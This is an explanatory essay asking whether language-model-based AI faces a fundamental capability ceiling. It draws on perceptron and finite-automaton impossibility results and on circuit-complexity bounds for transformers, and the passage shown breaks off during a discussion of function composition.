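# Is Current AI Hitting a Fundamental Ceiling? Harder Problems and the Search for a Class AI Cannot Solve

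## The question, the systems it concerns and the argument in three steps

A large language model is a computer program that continues the text it is given. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Text-based AI, meaning any system built on a language model, with or without extra tools, has improved quickly for several years. For about as long, critics have argued that it is close to a fundamental ceiling, a level of ability that it could not exceed even with more data, computing power or training. A common reply is that the problems these systems can't yet solve are only harder than the ones they can, and that nobody has identified a precise class of problems above the ceiling that differs in kind. This reply rests on a three-step argument, and a critic can dispute each step.

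### How text-based AI works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, the network produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Software picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. One such run is a forward pass, and it yields one token. The probability that the model assigns to a whole text is therefore a product, in which each token depends only on those before it:

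p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Nearly all current models use a network design called the transformer, a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second calculation reworks the result before passing it up. *My AI predictions for 2027* (Lunt, 2025) points out that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. Information goes up the stack and never down, so a single pass can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence. Adding 23 and 15 is within this limit. Lunt's example of a problem that exceeds it is counting the steps the Collatz procedure takes to get from 27 to 1. Each step halves the number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd. There are 111 steps, and each depends on the result of the previous one, so a model could give the answer in a single pass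 only if it had memorised it.

Developers begin by setting the network's weights, its billions of adjustable numbers, to random values. They then run the network over existing text and nudge the weights so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, which makes Claude, discussed this stage with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel early in 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Training takes trillions of tokens, far more words than any person encounters in a lifetime, and the breadth of the text matters as well as the quantity. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web, and Amodei recalled that it could take a list of house sizes and prices and continue the pattern. That amounts to a crude linear regression, which nobody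 had trained the model to do.

A model can get around the limit on a single pass by writing down its steps. If it writes 27, 82, 41, 124 and so on, each step needs only simple arithmetic, and later passes can read the earlier numbers. These written steps are called the chain of thought. Lunt regards it as a hack, and compares the model to a person who must stop every ten seconds, write one word, and forget everything about the problem except the words on the page. This comparison overstates the loss, because the software keeps intermediate results from earlier passes and attention can draw on them. The actual restriction is that each layer receives input only from the layers below it, so the top layer's output can return to the bottom only as a written token. One reader commented on Lunt's essay that the brain may be just as shallow, because a conscious reaction takes about 200 milliseconds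 and a neuron takes about one millisecond to affect its neighbours, so at most 200 neurons can act in sequence.

Developers now add a second stage of training that rewards correct answers. *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek made its model r1 this way. DeepSeek gave an existing language model hard problems and trained it to do more of whatever it had done when its answer was right, and less of whatever it had done when its answer was wrong. The method doesn't require worked solutions, but it does require a way to check each answer, so it suits checkable tasks such as contest mathematics and programming. The result is a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers. According to Amodei, scores on checkable tasks rise with the logarithm of training time, so each doubling of training time adds roughly the same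 amount.

Tools extend the system further. The model writes a request as text, such as a short program, and ordinary software runs it and adds the output to the text that the model reads on the next pass. A model that works towards a goal in this way over many rounds is an agent. Several agents can share a problem, with one dividing up the work and the others sending back their results as text. So a network that cannot multiply two long numbers in one pass may be part of a system that multiplies them easily.

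As of December 2026, such systems have settled open research problems in mathematics. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, noted that many of the advances came from general-purpose models with no special mathematical training. At Anthropic, models were writing 90 per cent of the lines of code by early 2026, though Amodei called that a weak measure of progress. These systems still make elementary errors. *Current Limitations of LLMs* (2026), a survey from July, reports that they occasionally invent countries.

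### Four things that people call a ceiling

People who say AI has hit a ceiling may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The ceiling may be a limit of the method. If so, there is a class of problems that AI cannot solve, however much its developers enlarge or train it, unless they change the method. Carlini compares this to trying to reach the moon. A taller tower brings you closer, and a hot-air balloon closer still, but physics explains why neither can get there.

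Progress can also stop for lack of computing power, data or money, even when the method could still take it further. This is a resource limit, and the moon landings are again an example. NASA's share of the US federal budget rose tenfold in the three years after 1958 and fourfold in the next four, then halved within another five. The rockets still worked when the landings ended in 1972, but the government was no longer willing to pay for them.

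Unreliability is different again. A system that proves a theorem on nine attempts out of ten can prove the theorem, but its failures are a problem for anyone who depends on it. *Current Limitations of LLMs* ranks reliability as the biggest obstacle for present models and the one where improvement is clearest. Unreliability partly overlaps with the limit of a method, because an error rate that no amount of training could reduce would itself be a sign of a bounded method.

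*The great Generative AI unraveling*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), is mainly about disappointing profits. Marcus writes that training costs are rising, competition has pushed prices down, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia had fallen 29 per cent in six months. He also complains that the systems are unreliable, but allows that they may be improving, though too slowly to justify the trillions that investors have put in. The ceiling would be fundamental only if the method itself were limited, and profits don't show whether it is, because a company can lose money on a machine that solves everything its customers bring or make money on one that will never improve.

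### The argument and what a critic can dispute

Put as exactly as it allows, the argument runs:

1. A bounded method leaves a distinct class of problems that it cannot solve.
2. Years of searching have found no such class for text-based AI that other solvers can handle.
3. Present failures are therefore better explained as harder problems than as signs of a bounded method.

A distinct class is a set of problems that a person or some other solver can solve, and that one can define without mentioning difficulty or AI's failures, so "whatever language models get wrong" does not qualify. A harder problem needs more steps, search, knowledge or reliability than one already solved, but not a different kind of ability.

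The argument has no single originator. Its clearest published statement is probably Carlini's, from March 2025, a week before he joined Anthropic. He had once been fairly sure that training on next-token prediction could not produce coherent text longer than a few paragraphs. After models passed that line and others, he concluded that he could draw no sharp line, only "a continuous gradual spectrum of difficulty". He asks anyone who disagrees to commit in advance to a specific line, and suggests four, three of which he judged partly wrong. One is that models cannot learn from a few examples, but OpenAI's o3 had solved visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI test with fewer than four examples each. Another is that models cannot surpass their training data, but chess models trained on weak players' games had played better than any of those players. He thought chain of thought answered the third, that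 models can reason only a fixed number of steps ahead. He found the fourth, that models cannot produce new knowledge, hard even to state, because most new things apply old ideas to different problems. Carlini does not take the third step of the argument, however. He still expects something fundamental to get in the way, though he admits he has no idea what.

The first step requires a bounded method to have a distinct class of problems it can never solve. Any bounded method has some problems beyond its reach, but they might have no noticeable feature in common. The step also depends on what counts as the method. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, lists the landmark discoveries behind current models, including the transformer in 2017 and chain of thought in 2024. If chain of thought was a change of method, the older language models may well have been bounded, and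 their developers got past the limit by replacing them. If it was an improvement to the same method, a defender can count every future repair as another improvement and never lose the argument. The fair approach is to specify the system first, say a transformer of any size with chain of thought and a code interpreter, and then look for what it cannot do.

Critics have published many candidates against the second step. Some fail because no other solver does better. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) includes the halting problem, the proven impossibility of a general procedure that tells whether any given program will ever stop, but concedes that this limit applies to every computational system. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) proves that a model cannot perform some families of tasks correctly through prompting alone,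 even with unlimited data. Part of the reasoning is that language carries limited information and may fail to convey which task the user has in mind. A person who received only the same words would be stuck for the same reason, and the proposed remedies, such as images and external memory, do not replace the model. The mathematical bounds on transformers reported by Quanta Magazine (2025) are stronger candidates. They concern problems that must be solved by combining the solutions to smaller ones, which people do routinely, but how much the bounds matter depends on which version of the system they cover.

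Lunt comes nearest to naming a class in plain words. He divides human thinking into two "complexity classes". Shallow thinking includes recall and all step-by-step processing of information, however elaborate. Deep thinking happens when the unconscious mind makes a useful new connection, as in a clever joke or a scientific breakthrough. He thinks language models are terrible at it. However, he gives no test for whether a task requires deep thinking, and he admits, "I can't prove anything. I'm just guessing." He discounts success at olympiad mathematics because the models have seen millions of similar problems, but one could discount almost any success that way.

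Other candidates have not held up well. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Solved and Unsolved Problems in Graph Theory* (February 2026) describes a model that handled a solved problem well but made no progress on an open one. The paper's explanation is that searching for counterexamples is not part of how language models work, though it tested only one model on one open problem. By August, the mathematician Timothy Gowers was discussing a series of AI results in which models had found counterexamples. He added that they could also find difficult proofs, according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*.

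The search is still not thorough. Researchers mostly set problems that they can grade easily, so they could have missed a class of problems without checkable answers.

The third step is an inference to the best explanation, so it fails if a better explanation exists. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* offers the most careful rival explanation. It grants that models could in principle do all the simple tasks they stumble on, and would do them easily if trained on them. But it argues that if all their other training has not carried over to things an elementary school child could manage, they probably lack a general ability to deal with novelty. A list of individual problems would never expose this defect, because models would solve each problem as soon as developers trained them on it. The class that AI cannot solve would be "tasks unlike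 anything in training", and its members would change with each new model.

Some people who build the systems take a version of this seriously. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked three of them for the most likely technical reason that superintelligence might still not exist in 2036. Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, described systems that excel at everything people put into a benchmark or training environment but never generalise enough to close the gap to real work. Millidge thought this unlikely because training by reward already produces some generalisation. *Foom & Doom 1* instead proposes an undiscovered "core of intelligence" that would need very little computing power to train, with the human brain as proof that it can exist. If that is right, the difference between brains and language models could lie in how much computing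 power they need to learn, and not necessarily in which problems they can solve.

Carlini says he is undecided about who bears the burden of proof. Someone who promises a machine that can do anything a person can do should show that it is possible. But when a trend has held while models grew a millionfold in scale, someone who predicts its end should also give a reason. The failure to find a class of problems that AI cannot solve is a reason to doubt the ceiling only to the extent that a search would have found one. Searches did find such classes for some older methods, such as the perceptron, a simple neural network of the 1950s.

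## How a bounded method shows itself: perceptrons, finite automata and what they teach

Perceptrons and finite automata are simple enough that mathematicians have proved exactly what some of them cannot do. Both handle more as they get bigger, so someone who saw only their test results could easily miss these limits.

### One threshold unit and XOR

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in the late 1950s. Its basic part is a threshold unit, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. With two inputs x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, weights α and β, and threshold θ, the unit outputs 1 exactly when αx₁ + βx₂ > θ. Training adjusts α, β and θ.

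A unit like this can compute AND, for instance with both weights at 1 and the threshold at 1.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 turns it into OR. It cannot compute XOR, or "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. To do so, its three numbers would have to satisfy four inequalities, one for each possible input:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so α > θ.
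- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so β > θ.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so α + β ≤ θ.

Adding the two middle lines gives α + β > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least as large as θ, so α + β > θ, which contradicts the last line. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967) gives the same argument for the negation of XOR, which is 1 when the inputs agree.

More training cannot help a single perceptron learn XOR. *Perceptrons* (2024), a chapter of lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, proves that if any weights separate the two groups of training examples, Rosenblatt's training rule will find such weights after at most R²/γ² corrections, where R is the length of the longest input vector and γ is the distance from the dividing line to the nearest example. XOR has no dividing line, because if you plot the four inputs as the corners of a square, the two that should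 give 1 sit at opposite corners. The rule therefore keeps correcting the weights forever.

### Parity, connectedness and added layers

Minsky and Papert were more interested in larger machines that classify pictures. A picture here is a grid of squares, each filled or empty. Each detector in the machine's first stage computes a yes-or-no function of at most k squares. A threshold unit then weighs the detectors' outputs and produces the machine's answer. The order of a question is the smallest k for which such a machine can answer it.

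Some questions about the whole picture have a low order. Convexity, for example, has order 3 at most, because each detector can check two squares and the one midway between them, and fire if the outer two are filled and the middle one is empty. The figure is convex if no detector fires.

Parity, the question of whether the number of filled squares is odd, has the highest possible order. Its order equals the number of squares in the grid, so at least one detector must take input from every square. The proof uses symmetry. Rearranging the squares doesn't change how many are filled, so we can average the machine's weights over every rearrangement without changing any verdict. The weighted total then depends only on t, the number of filled squares, and is a polynomial in t of degree at most k, where k is the largest number of squares any detector takes input from. To get parity right on a grid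 of n squares, this polynomial must switch sides of the threshold each time t increases by 1, from 0 to n, so it must cross the threshold at least n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross at most k times, so k must be at least n.

Connectedness, the question of whether the filled squares form a single piece, has no fixed order either, because the order it requires keeps rising as the grid grows. The case of k = 2, where detectors have two inputs, can be checked by hand. On a grid with seven rows of four squares, where the first, third, fifth and seventh rows are completely filled, the figure is in one piece only if each of the three rows in between has at least one filled square. Six filled squares in those three rows connect the figure if they divide 4, 1 and 1, but not if they divide 3, 3 and 0. Both arrangements have six filled squares, six pairs of filled squares in the same row and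 nine pairs in different rows. After averaging, the detectors can contribute only these counts, so the machine gives both figures the same total and must misclassify one of them.

Minsky and Papert published a book-length version in 1969, and *Reading Perceptrons* (Liu, 2023) goes through its theorems. One gives the exact boundary for topological questions, whose answers don't change when the figure is stretched or bent. A machine of limited order can answer such a question only if the answer depends solely on the figure's Euler number, which is the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes. A solid disc has Euler number 1, and so does a disc next to a ring, which has two pieces and one hole. The first figure is connected and the second is not, so no machine of limited order can recognise connectedness on all grids. Another theorem shows that context can also put a task beyond these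 machines. Detectors with two inputs are enough to recognise a picture that consists of a horizontal line across the grid, but no limited order is enough to recognise a picture that contains such a line among other marks.

Removing the restriction on detectors formally removes the limit. Minsky and Papert prove that a machine can answer any question about a figure if it has a detector for every set of squares, each firing when its whole set is filled. For parity, however, the machine needs all of those detectors, and the required weights at least double with each added square. Storing the weights takes twice as much memory as a lookup table that lists every figure with an even number of squares.

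Adding a second layer of threshold units lets a perceptron detect whether the number of filled squares is odd. Unit 0 fires when more than 0 squares are filled, unit 1 when more than 1 are filled, and so on. The output unit adds these signals with alternating weights of +1 and −1. With three filled squares, units 0, 1 and 2 fire and the total is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. With four, the total is 0. The total is positive exactly when the number of filled squares is odd. For two squares this is XOR, computed as "at least one" minus "both".

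Minsky and Papert gave this construction in 1967, but they didn't think layers would help much with connectedness. They were "quite certain" that a two-layer machine still couldn't recognise the deeper geometric properties. This was a guess about how large the machine would have to be, since a two-layer machine can recognise any set of figures if it has one unit for each of them. They admitted that their methods of proof didn't carry over to such machines, so they had no theorem to support the guess. According to *Perceptrons*, researchers knew at the time that networks with several layers could express XOR, but not how to train them, and the XOR theorem was one cause of the slump in AI research in the 1970s. Later networks avoided the limit because both the design and the training method had changed.

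An ordinary step-by-step program could easily solve both problems. For parity, it goes through the squares one at a time and flips a single stored bit at each filled one. For connectedness, it scans the grid in a fixed order and follows the figure's boundary whenever it reaches a filled square after an empty one. If the boundary leads to a square earlier in the order, the program has already found this piece and resumes its scan. If the boundary closes without reaching an earlier square, the piece is new and the figure is disconnected. The program stores only its current place in the scan and its current place on the boundary. On a grid of about a million squares, these two positions take about 40 bits.

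### A machine with a fixed number of states

A finite automaton reads a string of symbols from left to right. Its only memory is its current state, which is one of a fixed number of states. That state and the next symbol together determine the state it moves to. When the string ends, the automaton accepts or rejects it based on its final state.

*Proving non-regularity* (Har-Peled and Parthasarathy, 2009) shows that no finite automaton can accept the strings ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, in which some number of a's is followed by the same number of b's, and reject everything else. Suppose an automaton with k states could do this, and consider its state after one a, two a's, and so on up to k + 1 a's. There are k + 1 cases but only k states, so by the pigeonhole principle two different numbers of a's, i and j, leave it in the same state. If i b's follow in each case, the automaton must accept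 both strings or reject both, because it reads the same symbols from the same state. But it should accept i a's followed by i b's and reject j a's followed by i b's, so it gets one of them wrong.

A stack solves the problem. It is a pile of markers that can grow without limit, but the machine can reach only the top one. The machine adds a marker for each a and removes one for each b. It accepts if the pile runs out exactly when the string does and no a has come after a b. Grammars can have the same power. The single rule "replace S with aSb, or with nothing" produces exactly the right strings. *On the Limits of Finite-State Description*, a 1956 report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the general theorem that grammars built from rules of this kind can describe every language that a finite automaton can, and some that it can't.

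The same year, the linguist Noam Chomsky used this sort of result against statistical models of language. He argued in *Three Models for the Description of Language* that no finite-state process could serve as a grammar of English, and that statistical approximations based on longer and longer runs of words would come no closer to one. Language models are statistical models too, yet they write grammatical English. This is compatible with Chomsky's proof, which depends on sentences nested inside one another to any depth, whereas people rarely go beyond a few levels. A transformer also does far more with the earlier words than look them up in a table of frequencies. A method can therefore fail on a well-defined class of problems and still do nearly everything people want from it.

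### How a ceiling can look like a slope

Finite automata have a ceiling, but a tester who knows nothing about them and tries one on longer and longer strings will probably miss it. To judge every string of up to 10 a's and 10 b's correctly, the machine needs 22 states: 11 for the number of a's so far, 10 for the number of b's still due, and one for strings that have already gone wrong. It needs 202 states for up to 100 of each letter, and 2,002 for up to 1,000. If its makers add enough states every year, next year's machine will easily handle the strings that this year's gets wrong. The tester will probably conclude that long strings are only harder than short ones and that the method has no ceiling.

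No amount of testing would correct the mistake. Har-Peled and Parthasarathy note that if you keep only a language's strings up to some maximum length, a finite automaton can recognise that set, however large the maximum. Every benchmark is finite, so some automaton could get full marks on it. A benchmark can show that a particular machine fails, but showing that every machine of that design must fail takes an argument about the design.

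The two cases differ in which part has to grow. The automaton's states are its only memory, so it needs more of them as the problem grows. The machine with a stack handles strings of any length with the same few states and rules, and longer strings require only more steps and a taller stack. Parity shows the same contrast, since the two-layer network needs a unit for every square, while the step-by-step program stays the same on every grid. The test has to allow working storage to grow, because any physical computer has a finite memory and is strictly speaking a finite automaton. But if a laptop runs out of memory, its owner can add more and run the same program.

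In a language model, the weights are fixed, and the working storage is the chain of thought plus any files and programs the model can use as tools. A proper test would keep the weights fixed, lengthen the problem and let the working storage grow in proportion. If the same model keeps succeeding, the longer problems only needed more steps. If it fails beyond some length however much storage it has, and only a bigger or retrained model gets further, its behaviour resembles the automaton's. Comparing one year's model with the next cannot settle this, because developers tend to change the size, the training and the length of the chain of thought together.

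Random errors make even the proper test hard to interpret. A model that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time will complete 1,000 steps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time, so falling scores on long puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi may come from random errors alone. Letting the model check and redo its work can distinguish these errors from a limit in its method, because checking can correct random errors but can't give an automaton states that it lacks.

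### What a distinct class has to satisfy

The perceptron and automaton results have five features in common, and together these make reasonable criteria for a distinct class:

1. There is an exact rule for which problems belong to it.
2. The rule doesn't mention difficulty. Parity on a grid of four squares is trivial for a child and belongs to the class all the same.
3. The failure persists when the method gets more size, data or training but is otherwise unchanged.
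4. A known mechanism explains the failure.
5. Some other solver succeeds.

Parity satisfies all five for perceptrons of limited order, and the strings of a's and b's satisfy them for finite automata. The halting problem satisfies the first four for any computer program but fails the last, since nobody has shown that people can do better.

The fourth criterion matters most, because finite tests can't establish the third. Liu describes a candidate that lacks only the proof. A robot moves around the grid with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. Minsky and Papert conjectured that it could not decide connectedness, although it could if it had one pebble to put down and pick up again. They could not prove the conjecture, and a brief search in 2023 found no proof by anyone else. Without a proof, we can't rule out that a better-designed robot of the same kind would succeed.

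A result can also satisfy all five criteria and still have little bearing on the systems people use. A good claim about the limits of language models should therefore meet three further standards. It should rest on a theorem that applies to real systems or on a strong trend in measurements, since results on toy problems have often failed to carry over. It should explain why the limit has not affected the abilities that impress people, such as writing code, and why it would still matter later. Finally, it should give a reason to expect that researchers' attempts to remove the limit will fail.

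Chomsky's theorem falls short of the second standard when used to predict that statistical models will never write good English. The perceptron theorems fall short of the third, because researchers could add layers and eventually learned to train them. Carlini gives a similar example from computer hardware. Physics still rules out a computer with a million vacuum tubes per square inch, but engineers switched to transistors.

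### What the absence of a known class shows

If no candidate for text-based AI meets the criteria, how much should that lower one's confidence that the method is bounded? *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2013) examines a closely related question in the philosophy of science, namely when scientists' failure to find an alternative to a theory counts as evidence for the theory.

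Bayes' theorem shows how much the answer depends on the thoroughness of the search. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Start with a probability of 0.5 that the method is bounded. If it is bounded, let the chance that researchers would still have found no distinct class by now be 0.4. If it isn't, let that chance be 0.95, which leaves a small allowance for a mistaken discovery that everyone accepts. Then:

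P(bounded | no class found) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.2 / 0.675 ≈ 0.30

The failure to find a class has lowered the probability from 0.5 to about 0.3. That is a real change, but nowhere near a refutation. Other inputs give quite different results:

| Starting probability that the method is bounded | Chance of finding no class if it is bounded | Resulting probability that it is bounded |
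|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.77 |

The starting probability is largely a matter of judgement. Carlini expected some fundamental obstacle on the grounds that people who scale a technology by many orders of magnitude usually run into problems they didn't foresee. Someone who gives that experience a lot of weight might start at 0.8 and could remain above one half without being inconsistent.

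The chance of finding nothing is easier to examine, because it depends partly on how hard people have looked. In *LLLMs*, Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected almost 250,000 research papers from 2022 to early 2025 and identified 14,648 that discuss limitations of large language models. By the first quarter of 2025, these made up more than 30 per cent of all papers on the models. Reasoning was the most common subject, followed by generalisation, hallucination, bias and security. With this much research, it would be surprising if an obvious class had been missed.

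However, most of this work was not a search for a distinct class. Kostikova and colleagues labelled 445 papers by hand to check their automatic sorting. Of these, 277 mentioned a limitation, but 169 did so only briefly, for instance to justify a new method, and nine were entirely about limitations. Papers on bias or security could hardly reveal a class of unsolvable problems. Many researchers also test the same few models on the same benchmarks, so the papers are not independent searches. As the automaton shows, even a very large number of benchmark results can leave a class undiscovered.

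In 1967, almost a decade after Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, Minsky and Papert remarked that the large literature on it seemed to contain nothing about what the machine was capable of learning. Researchers had concentrated on how well it learned. No one had identified a class of problems it could not learn, but anyone who took that as evidence that the perceptron was unbounded would have been wrong. Minsky and Papert found such a class by analysing the design, and the proof that a perceptron cannot learn XOR needs only four inequalities.

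Even then, intuition was a poor guide to which problems belonged to it. Convexity has order 3 at most, while connectedness, which might seem about equally hard, has no fixed order. Minsky and Papert also found two questions that single-input detectors can answer separately, but joining them with AND produces a question with no fixed order. Conversely, "the figure is in one piece or has a hole" has order 2, although neither half of the question has a fixed order. The perceptron is about as simple as a learning machine can be. In a network with many layers and billions of weights, researchers could find many failures without recognising what they had in common.

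A bounded method could also fail on scattered functions that form no class anyone could define. Even six yes-or-no inputs allow 2⁶⁴ possible yes-or-no functions, about 18 billion billion, and hardly any have a name or a short description. This worry is weaker than it seems, because a function with no short description is hard for every solver. Computing it takes something like a lookup table, so people would fail too.

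Still, the possibility limits how far a failed search can lower the probability of a bounded method. The 0.4 in the example could come from a 0.75 chance that a bounded method has a class that people can define and a 0.8 chance that the search would have found it. Multiplying them gives a 0.6 chance of finding the class, which leaves a 0.4 chance of finding nothing. If the first figure were only 0.5, even a perfect search that found nothing would lower the probability of a bounded method only to about 0.34.

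The most informative approach is therefore to analyze the design itself, which is how the perceptron's limits were found. Theorists have analyzed the transformer this way using circuit complexity, the study of how large and deep a network must be to solve a given problem. Their results are the candidates most likely to satisfy the fourth criterion.

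## What theorems prove about transformers, and what they leave open

The sharpest limits theorists have proved for transformers concern a single forward pass, where the number of layers caps how many operations can run in sequence. A longer input gives each layer more to compute in parallel but doesn't add layers.

### One forward pass as a shallow circuit

Circuit complexity treats a calculation like this as a circuit, which is a network of simple gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. A problem belongs to the class TC0 if circuits of some constant depth can solve it for every input length n and their size grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Each gate can take any number of inputs and computes AND, OR, NOT or majority, which is 1 when more than half of the inputs are 1. A majority gate is a perceptron's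 threshold unit with equal weights, so TC0 is roughly what threshold units can do in a fixed number of layers. The two-layer network that detects an odd number of filled squares is a circuit of this kind.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that everything a transformer computes in one pass lies in TC0. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem with its conditions, which are that the number of layers stays fixed as inputs get longer, the context grows at most as a power of the input length n, and each number inside the network has on the order of log n bits. The theorem holds because majority gates can count, which lets a circuit do each operation in an attention head in constant depth. The head multiplies pairs of short numbers, adds up one product per token and divides by a total. Because the number of layers is fixed, the whole network also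 needs only constant depth. *Ceiling of a Task* adds that running the model a constant number of times, with each run reading the output of the earlier ones, also stays within TC0.

The condition on precision matters. *LED* (2026), a paper on language models that write text in a different order, explains that if a transformer's numbers keep the same few bits however long the input is, the transformer falls into a smaller class called AC0. Circuits in AC0 have no majority gates and can't even compute parity. Many deployed models use 16 bits or fewer, and the base-2 logarithm of a million is only about 20, so at the lengths people use, neither constant nor logarithmic precision is clearly the right idealisation.

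### Composing permutations of five objects

Keeping track of five things while someone rearranges them is the best candidate for a problem that people find easy but that lies outside TC0. Suppose five cards lie in the order ABCDE, and you follow a list of instructions for moving them. "Swap the first two" gives BACDE, and "move the last card to the front" then gives EBACD. The same two instructions in the opposite order give AEBCD. Because the order matters, counting how often each instruction occurs isn't enough, although it would be for parity.

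Five cards have only 120 possible orders, so a finite automaton with 120 states can track their order through a list of rearrangements of any length. Nobody knows how to do this at constant depth, as a transformer would have to in one pass. However, a transformer can match a's with b's in one pass by counting, which the automaton cannot do.

A circuit can do some of this work in parallel, because two neighbouring instructions combine into a single rearrangement. It merges the list in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, and so on, so a list of 1,024 instructions takes ten rounds. NC1 is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose gates have two inputs each and whose depth grows with the logarithm of n. It contains all of TC0. If it also contains problems outside TC0, following the cards is one of them.

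David Barrington proved this in the 1980s by showing that rearrangements of five cards can imitate any logical formula in NC1. Rearrangement a stands for "x is true", and leaving the cards alone stands for "x is false". Rearrangement b and y work the same way. The four steps are to do a, do b, undo a and undo b. If x is false, only b and its reversal remain, and they cancel. If y is false, a and its reversal cancel. The cards end up in a new order only if both are true, so the four steps compute x AND y. With five cards, some choices of a and b give a result that can stand for a true statement in a larger formula, and this can be repeated to any depth. With four or fewer, the repeated construction eventually leaves the cards where they started.

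The problem becomes easy for a transformer that writes down the order of the cards after each instruction, since each new line depends only on the previous line and one instruction. He and colleagues tested this with the 60 rearrangements of five objects that amount to an even number of swaps. They trained small transformers, mostly with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements. The models that wrote the running result solved lists of every length. When the researchers erased the written steps before the model answered, accuracy fell to chance, one in 60. Models trained without written steps solved short lists, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. With more layers, the collapse came at greater lengths. Among models trained to write a set number of steps, only those with one step per rearrangement solved the task.

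He and colleagues also erased the chains of thought of larger open-weight reasoning models. On the card problem in words, these models then did no better than guessing. On the contest mathematics sets AIME and MATH-500, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. The mathematics result is weaker evidence about TC0, because nobody knows what a shallow circuit could score on those problems, and a model trained to rely on written reasoning might do badly without it even on questions that could be answered in one pass.

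The theorem also explains less about large models than it seems to. Merging in pairs takes few rounds because each round halves the list, and *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) cites a 2023 proof that shallow transformers can simulate automata through shortcuts. If each round took two layers, GPT-3's 96 layers could merge about 280 trillion rearrangements in 48 rounds, far more than any context window can hold. So if a large model can't follow 100 rearrangements in one pass, it probably didn't learn the shortcut in training. People can't take in such a list at a glance either, so they go through it line by line and remember where the cards are.

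### The separation is still unproved

Nobody has proved that NC1 is larger than TC0, so the claim that one pass can't follow every list of rearrangements depends on a conjecture. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems, listed the question as open when its compiler last checked it on 10 August 2026. The bounds it reports are weak. A circuit of threshold gates with depth d needs about n^(1+c^(−d)) wires to compute the parity of n inputs, with c ≈ 2.41. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 1.5 million wires for a million inputs at depth four, or 1.5 wires per input. Proving the same bound for every c above 1, for a problem as hard as any in NC1, would show that NC1 is larger than TC0.

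There is a known obstacle to closing this gap. TC0 circuits can probably compute functions that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. Most known methods of proving lower bounds would provide an efficient test that can, so they can't work here unless cryptographers are wrong about those functions.

AI systems settled many questions in this field during the autumn of 2026, so a problem that was open in August may since have been solved. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the company's results up to 7 October, lists 40 groups of papers in theoretical computer science. These include bounds for circuits of depth three and depth five, but no separation of TC0 from NC1. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, a statement about circuits that add and multiply numbers. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog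 Computational Complexity, that the proof doesn't provide a technique for separating the traditional classes. Whether TC0 and NC1 are different still appears to be an open question in early December.

Most complexity theorists expect TC0 and NC1 to differ, but they have had reason to be careful with such expectations since October 2026, when OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis set a minimum on the time needed to decide whether certain logical formulas can be made true. Researchers had derived many other hardness results from it, as Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and those results lost their support. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports lowering his confidence in P ≠ NP, the field's central conjecture, from 97 to 95 per cent after the refutation and raising it to 96 after VP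 ≠ VNP was proved. Neither result suggests that TC0 equals NC1.

He and colleagues state that no shallow circuit can beat guessing on the 60 rearrangements. At logarithmic precision, this claim must also depend on the conjecture, because an unconditional proof would separate the classes. At constant precision it needs no conjecture, because theorists have proved that AC0 can't compose permutations of five objects. The unproven conjecture therefore matters most to someone who wants a theorem about every transformer. Even if it is true, it limits only what a transformer can do in one pass, and a transformer can get around that limit by writing out intermediate steps.

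### Looking up the result of a lookup

Some bounds on what a transformer can compute in a single pass don't depend on any conjecture. Suppose a text lists everyone's teacher and everyone's mother, and then asks for the mother of Anna's teacher. Answering requires function composition, which means looking up f(x) in one table and then looking up the result in another to get g(f(x)). Binghui Peng, Srini Narayanan and Christos Papadimitriou proved in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) that a one-layer transformer can't do this reliably once the tables are large enough.

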